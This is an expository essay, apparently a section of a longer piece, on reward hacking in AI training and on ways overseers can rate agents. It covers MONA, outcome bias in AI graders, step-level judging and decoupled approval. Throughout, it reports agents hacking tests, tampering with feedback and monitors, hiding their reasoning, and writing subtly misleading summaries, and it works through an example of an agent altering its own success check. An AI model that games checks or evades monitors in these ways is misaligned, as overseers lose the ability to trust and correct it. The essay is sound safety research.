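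Heath then replaced the exact approval with a learned one. He trained two simple statistical models on examples from the grid world, one to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and the other to predict whether it would lead to a hack, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it achieved the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

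The lack of hacking is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it. The low success rate is also weak evidence against learned approval, because Heath's best agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and he ran most versions only once. He acknowledges that longer training might produce a capable agent or bring the hacking back.

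His overseer also learned from examples already labelled as hacks. MONA is most useful for hacks that nobody can recognise, and an overseer could not learn about those from labelled examples. Even so, the gap between 99.9% and 11.9% shows how much the original grid-world result depended on an almost perfect source of approval.

### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent will usually earn less reward than an ordinary one. In the coding and loan experiments this was an advantage, because the extra reward came from hacking. But the method also discourages good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in a 2016 game of Go between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a mistake until they later understood that it was brilliant. An overseer judging it in advance would probably have rejected it.

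MONA also does not protect against hacks that take a single step. In the coding experiment, some agents wrote programs that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. A separate, small penalty for long programs removed the incentive to do this.

The protection MONA gives therefore depends on what counts as a step. As with the period that courts examine in police shootings, a longer step includes more of the context but also more that can go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps short enough that the overseer can evaluate them accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable damage in one. Designers can also let the agent plan a few steps ahead. In versions of the grid world where blocking the camera took more boxes, agents could plan further ahead without learning the hack. Designers of a real system would not know how many steps the shortest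 hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

Short-sighted training may also fail to produce a short-sighted agent. Richard Ngo raised this objection in 2020, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent may pursue goals that its training did not directly reward. A language model has already learned from human writing how people make long plans, and MONA does not remove that knowledge.

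Sceptics also argue that an overseer who could judge every action perfectly could specify a perfect outcome reward, making MONA unnecessary. The usual answer is that real overseers make mistakes, and that mistakes in approval are less dangerous. A flawed outcome reward encourages the agent to search for any plan that exploits the flaw, however long, while mistaken approval encourages one bad action at a time and lets the overseer judge the next action afresh. This argument is good when each action is small and the overseer's mistakes are unrelated, but much weaker if the overseer makes the same mistake at every step.

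When Farquhar and colleagues presented MONA at a machine learning conference in July 2025, they did not recommend it for the systems of the time because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They advised better monitoring first. That advice now looks weaker. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one coding benchmark. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests.

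Rogero finds no solution that keeps working as models become more capable. The remedies he discusses include making tests harder to exploit and monitoring the model's written reasoning, but using such a monitor in training can teach a model to hide its reasoning while it continues to hack. He does not discuss MONA as a remedy, and Heath's small study seems to be the only published test of it since 2025. A test on a current coding agent would have to measure how much supervision MONA requires as well as how often the agent hacks, because a task with 500 steps needs 500 approvals, while an outcome reward needs only one check at the end.

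## How an AI's overseer could use outcome information

MONA keeps results out of the overseer's ratings and so gives up information that is easy to collect and often useful. Courts and hospitals ignore results for some purposes and use them for others, which suggests five ways an overseer could learn from results without simply rewarding them. Except where a source is named, the descriptions of how each would work in training are inferences from legal and medical practice. Nobody seems to have tested all five together.

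### Rating the action before showing the result

The defence expert in the Beard case formed her opinion before she learned what had happened to the patient. An overseer can do the same by rating each action from the record up to that point and fixing the rating before reading the rest. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of AI judgments, shows that this is practical. Its AI judges rate each step of an agent's work using only the information the agent had at the time, without seeing the verdicts on earlier steps. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) argues that researchers should treat what an AI judge sees as part of the design of an evaluation. Researchers who run clinical trials already decide in advance what the person assessing the patients may know.

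Hiding the result from an AI overseer does not help if the result was in its training data. *HindsightBench* (2026) describes this problem in language models that have to reason as if it were, say, September 2008. A model trained on accounts of the financial crisis can silently draw on them, and removing company names does not fully prevent this. In one study it cites, a standard measure of AI trading agents' risk-adjusted returns fell by half once the test period went beyond their training data. An AI overseer should therefore rate new or invented tasks where possible, rather than famous old ones.

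An overseer may also be able to work out the result. In mathematics, a capable grader can solve the problem and check the answer, so hiding the answer achieves little.

### Can AI graders look past a right answer?

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* that AI graders often accept bad reasoning when the answer is right. They took correct solutions to maths problems and damaged the reasoning while keeping the answer, for example by deleting an essential step, shuffling the steps or replacing the argument with a circular one. Nine AI models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, with 3 reserved for flawless work. All nine could solve at least 94.7% of the problems themselves, but GPT-5 recognised only 51.6% of the damaged solutions as flawed, and the best grader, Claude Fable 5, recognised 83.4%.

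In one problem, a boy had 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the student had to find the number of trucks. The damaged solution cited an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and stated that the answer had to be 20. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, crediting the student with an equation the student never wrote.

Sun and colleagues used four models whose internal workings are open to researchers to test whether the answer itself was responsible. They replaced the internal activity produced by the right answer with the activity produced by a wrong one, and many verdicts flipped. This is stronger evidence than the grades alone because it shows that the answer helped cause the verdict.

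The 195 people who did a similar task solved 80.8% of the problems correctly and recognised 74.5% of the damaged solutions. Their accuracy dropped less than most models' does between solving and grading. But they worked only on the easier problems, and like the models, they often missed a deleted step. A missing step is also a debatable flaw, since a teacher might reasonably accept a solution that skips one.

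This bias is closely related to outcome bias but not identical to it, because a right answer is not quite the same as a lucky result. Human raters show outcome bias too, and *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from over 2,000 people, found it again with the bypass story. Replacing human raters with AI ones does not obviously solve the problem, and may make it worse if the AI raters were trained with rewards for right answers.

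### Rewarding steps or final answers

Most training for mathematical reasoning rewards the final answer. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls the weakness of this approach the "right answer for the wrong reason" problem. It adds that most research still checks only final answers, because nobody can list every correct route to a solution. Tests of agents that operate a computer have the same weakness. According to *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), they usually examine the computer's final state, although the agent may have taken hundreds of steps to reach it.

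Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured what such a check misses. He built a simulated customer support desk and a script that always handled refunds correctly, then inserted one fault at a time. In some runs, the agent refunded the right amount without first checking that the customer was eligible. An AI judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply could not detect this, because the reply was the same as in a correct run.

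The judge's raw detection rates overstated its performance. For four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the matching faultless runs just as often, so it did no better than guessing. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it caught all the faults of these four kinds and raised no false alarms in 100 faultless runs.

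When checking steps, the model rarely flagged replies in which the agent promised the customer something made up. A smaller model told to check each step flagged nearly every faulty run, but also every faultless one. The faults were simple and artificial, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well a judge would catch a capable agent that was hiding something.

Step-by-step ratings can also help in training. Earlier mathematics research summarised by Mohammadi found that feedback on steps produced better automatic graders than feedback on answers. Step feedback was also needed for correct reasoning, even when both kinds led to about as many right answers. But *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that recognising a right answer and finding a faulty step are different abilities that developers have to measure separately. Graders trained specifically to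 judge steps also struggled with Sun and colleagues' damaged solutions.

A step rating can also rely on hindsight. Some methods automatically score a step by how often it leads to a right answer, which is hindsight approval applied to individual steps. Farquhar and colleagues therefore exclude such scores from MONA.

### Letting a bad result start a review

Hospital peer review often begins with a bad outcome, but the reviewers are supposed to judge the care. Similarly, when an agent's action in training leads to a lost file or an angry customer, a second overseer could review it. That overseer would see only what the agent could have known and decide whether the first overseer's rating was a mistake. If the agent took a sensible risk, the rating would stand.

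Having a second overseer review only the actions that ended badly finds some of the first overseer's errors with little extra work, but it misses carelessness that ended well. It can also let results affect the scores. Suppose the second overseer lowers the rating of each action it reviews by one point on average. An action that ends badly 10% of the time then loses 0.1 points on average, while one that ends badly 2% of the time loses 0.02, even if the first was the better choice. A difference of 0.08 would hardly matter in a doctor's career, but training repeats it thousands of times. Reviewing a random sample of successes as well, without telling the second overseer which cases failed, would reduce both problems.

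### Weighing the result by its likelihood ratio

The falling barrel of flour was good evidence of negligence because barrels rarely fall when people take care. An overseer could apply the same test and lower a rating only when the result is much more likely after a careless action than after a careful one. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of AI decision-making, also objects to scoring decisions purely by their outcomes.

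A jury sees an accident only once, so it has to guess how much more likely the accident was with carelessness than with due care. An AI developer can often estimate this likelihood ratio by running a task a thousand times with an agent told to take care and a thousand times with one told to cut corners, then comparing the failure rates.

A good result can also be evidence of wrongdoing, as the ordinary agents' scores were in the loan experiment. Developers could look for other results that are too good to have been achieved honestly.

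The overseer's estimates go out of date as training changes the agent. If 10% of actions are careless, a result with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the probability of carelessness to 69%. If training has already cut careless actions to 1%, the same result raises it only to 17%. If the overseer still used the old figure, most of the actions it punished would be careful ones. And if the score depends on the result in any way, the agent may learn to be careless in ways that produce innocent-looking results.

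### Changing the standard for later rounds

American anaesthesiologists used hundreds of old injury claims to argue for better monitoring of future patients. An overseer could also pool results. After a round of training, the developers might find that agents that deleted old files without a backup lost something important in 5% of cases. They could then tell the overseer to mark down such deletions in the next round, without changing the old ratings. Pooling removes most of the luck, and because the change applies only to later actions, no action is rated by its own result.

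But the delay gives little protection if the overseer approves whatever worked in the last round. An action that produced a misleadingly good measurement in round one will look successful, so the overseer will approve it in round two and it will become more common. Actions are then still selected by their outcomes, only more slowly, even though the overseer always rates them in advance.

Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents, debated this difficulty online with the cryptographer Wei Dai. Dai asked why an overseer should not give a low rating to any action whose point it cannot see. The agent would do no better than its overseer, but developers could make the overseer more capable later. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an agent that may never use them will lose to competitors that can. By the time the overseer understands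 those actions, more capable agents will have found others that it doesn't understand.

Dai then suggested that the overseer could approve an action because it had been seen to work, without knowing why. Christiano answered that this brings back the original danger, because the agent may know that the action only appeared to work. His example was an agent that is supposed to protect a computer network and earns approval when its user sees no sign of an attack. It can earn that approval by disabling whatever would have revealed an attack. Christiano accepted that people constantly rely on what worked before, and that an overseer who refused to do so would give up a lot of performance. But an overseer who does rely on it faces this danger even without seeing the result of the action being rated.

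Dai objected that people run the same risk without any AI. Someone might try several ways to protect a network, find one that happens to fool the alarm, and keep using it. He was right that people make this mistake too, but training makes it far more likely. If one action in 10,000 fools the alarm, a person who tries ten has a 0.1% chance of finding one, while a training run that tries a million will find about 100.

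As a reasonable compromise, the overseer could require an explanation before adding a successful action to the standard. The anaesthesiologists could explain without statistics why an oxygen monitor might save a patient. This requirement would still exclude some good actions that nobody can explain, so it would only reduce the drawback that Christiano described.

### Testing the overseer's forecasts

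New York's health department judges surgeons by comparing predicted deaths with actual ones, but the same comparison can also show whether the predictions are accurate. Before seeing the result of an action, an overseer could state the probability that it will fail. The developers could then use the results to grade the overseer instead of the agent.

A standard way to grade forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability of failure and the result, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose a certain kind of action fails 20% of the time. An overseer who always predicts a 20% chance of failure will average 0.16, and one who always predicts 5% will average about 0.18. Chance could easily explain a gap that small after ten cases, but not after several thousand. Developers could then retrain the overconfident overseer or give its ratings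 less weight.

If the agent can tamper with how outcomes are measured, an overseer that learns to forecast those measurements accurately will predict a good reading when the agent tampers. The overseer should therefore forecast something the agent cannot alter, and it should not approve an action just because the forecast is high.

As a complementary test, *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* suggests giving the judge items whose quality people have already checked and seeing how well it tells them apart. For an overseer, these should include careless actions that succeeded and sensible ones that failed. Developers should not use a closely related model as the final examiner, because that would make the test circular, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* points out.

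### One task, three ways of scoring

An invented example shows how the methods differ. An agent has one night to move a shop's customer records to a new computer system. In the morning, an automatic check reports whether any records are missing. A completed move is worth 10 points to the shop, an unfinished one is worth 0, and permanently losing records is worth −100.

The agent can make a backup and move the records in batches, which finishes on time in 90% of cases and never loses anything. It can gamble by moving everything at once without a backup, which works in 95% of cases and destroys records in the other 5%. Or it can gamble and also alter the check so that it always reports success.

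The outcome reward is 10 if the check reports no missing records and 0 otherwise. For foresight approval, suppose the overseer knows the odds and rates each plan at its average value to the shop, but does not realise what altering the check will do and gives no credit for it. For hindsight approval, suppose the overseer starts from that rating but bases 90% of the final score on the morning's report.

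| Plan | Average value to the shop | Outcome reward | Hindsight approval | Foresight approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful move | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Gamble | 4.5 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Gamble with altered check | at most 4.5 | 10.0 | 9.45 | 4.5 |

Outcome reward favours altering the check, and it ranks even the honest gamble above the careful move. The developers could correct the second mistake by deducting 100 points for lost records, which would lower the gamble's score to 4.5. The deduction would not affect the plan that alters the check, because the altered check would never report a loss.

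Under hindsight approval, altering the check also scores higher than the careful move, but only because this overseer relies so heavily on the report. The careful move would score higher if the report counted for less than about 82% of the total. Ordinary outcome bias is much weaker than that. In Baron and Hershey's bypass case, the patient's death moved the average rating by about 15% of the scale. The danger comes from an overseer who doesn't understand the work and has little except the report to go on.

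Foresight approval rates the careful move well above the other options, and adding a review after every reported failure doesn't change the ratings in this example. Reviewers would look at the careful move on 10% of nights and the honest gamble on 5%, and would confirm both ratings. They would never look at the plan with the altered check, because it never produces a reported failure. So the developers also need to audit reported successes at random.

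Audits matter most if the agent convinces the overseer that the check was broken and needed repair. Suppose the overseer then rates the third plan 9.5, above the careful move. If the developers audit one night in ten and give a score of 0 whenever they find tampering, the plan's average score falls to 8.55, below the careful move. If the auditors recognise the tampering only half the time, the average is 9.03, which is still above the careful move. With a score of −100 for proven tampering, auditing one night in a hundred would be enough if the auditors always recognised it, but the agent would also have a strong reason to learn how to fool them.

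### Rating actions the agent did not take

An older paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), deals with tampering differently. At each step, the agent chooses two actions independently, carries out one, and asks the overseer to rate the other. It learns only from that rating, so an action that corrupts the ratings no longer raises its own rating in particular.

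Suppose an honest action deserves a rating of 1 and a tampering action deserves 0, but carrying out the tampering action adds 10 to the next rating. In ordinary training, the agent receives 1 for honesty and 10 for tampering. With decoupled approval, if the agent carries out each action half the time, half of each action's ratings include the extra 10 points. The averages are 6 for honesty and 5 for tampering, so honesty still rates one point higher.

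Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks encoded the feedback, and the agent could tamper with it by pushing them. With ordinary training, the agent tampered in 78% of episodes and collected almost no apples. With the best version of decoupled approval, it tampered in 6%, the same rate as an agent whose feedback was out of reach, and collected nearly as many apples as that agent. Approval without decoupling also did fairly well, with tampering in 18% of episodes.

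Penalising detected tampering did not work. The detector had been accurate on earlier agents, but the new agent learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered in 84% of episodes. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the most resistant bacteria alive. Audits carry the same risk if their findings are used in training. Developers could keep some audits out of training and use them only to decide whether to release the agent.

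Decoupled approval's guarantee assumes that tampering affects all ratings equally, an assumption Uesato and colleagues thought too strong for many real settings. For example, an agent could persuade its overseer that altering checks is good practice, which would raise the rating of that action in particular. The overseer also has to judge actions whose effects it will never see, and the experiment used a program with almost perfect knowledge of the task to do this.

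### Should raters see the consequences?

Liang and colleagues, who trained the shopping assistants, argue that hindsight removes the reward for false claims as long as the simulated result does not depend on what the assistant said. They argue that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, because the assistant cannot influence the errors to its own advantage.

The results support this. As training on immediate ratings continued, simulated customers became more satisfied while their purchases became less suitable. In the study with real people, the average rating of the assistant trained on immediate ratings fell by about a point, to 2.65 out of 5, once they learned whether their purchase was suitable. The rating of the assistant trained with hindsight barely changed. That assistant also invented facts less often on a general test, although it had been trained only on shopping.

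Farquhar and colleagues still expect foresight approval to be safer when systems are much more capable than people, citing the return of reward hacking in their loan experiment.

The two experiments differ in whether the agent could influence the simulated result. An assistant cannot change a television's resolution by describing it, but the wording of a loan summary could change the frozen model's decision. Hindsight is therefore a poor choice for agents that can edit files, run programs or influence the people who report the result, and many current agents can do all three.

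### Where the comparison with professionals fails

Courts influence doctors mostly by deterrence. A doctor reads about a ruling, understands the reason for it and decides to act differently. Training an AI involves no such step and strengthens whatever produced a high rating, whether or not the overseer meant to reward it. Fairness also matters less in training. Blaming a careful doctor for bad luck is objectionable mainly because it is unjust to the doctor, while developers can tolerate undeserved low scores that average out over training.

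A court can usually find another surgeon who knows about as much as the defendant. If an agent becomes better at a task than every person, its overseer has no such expert to consult. Baron and Hershey's reasoning would then favour looking at results, because the agent has much information that the overseer lacks. But knowing more than the overseer also makes it easier for the agent to manipulate the results.

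Professionals can shape the record too, as directors do when they commission reports for show, but nurses, colleagues and emails often provide an independent account. An AI agent may write almost the whole record itself, and it can mislead without stating anything false. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, one applicant had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The agent presented these figures as reassuring in its summary when the application described her as Welsh, but warned that she had very little money to spare when an otherwise identical application described her as English.

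Medicine can rely on doctors who trained in different places and sometimes disagree, whereas using copies of one AI model is more like asking the same doctor for a second opinion. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) notes that AI judges can miss errors when they share the weaknesses of the model they are judging. Asking them what a reasonable agent would do may not help. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that language models' judgments of negligence, like those of ordinary people, depended more on what people commonly do than on costs and benefits. If most agents skip a safety check, an AI grader might therefore judge it reasonable to skip.

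Under the business judgment rule, courts defer to directors who have no personal stake in the decision. That condition is even harder to carry over to an AI agent, because training teaches the agent to pursue high ratings, so it may have a stake in every action that affects how the overseer sees its work. Like a director with a conflict of interest, an agent that wants to change a test, a log or a monitor should have to justify the change to someone who can check it independently. The overseer should not approve the change merely because the agent followed a careful process.
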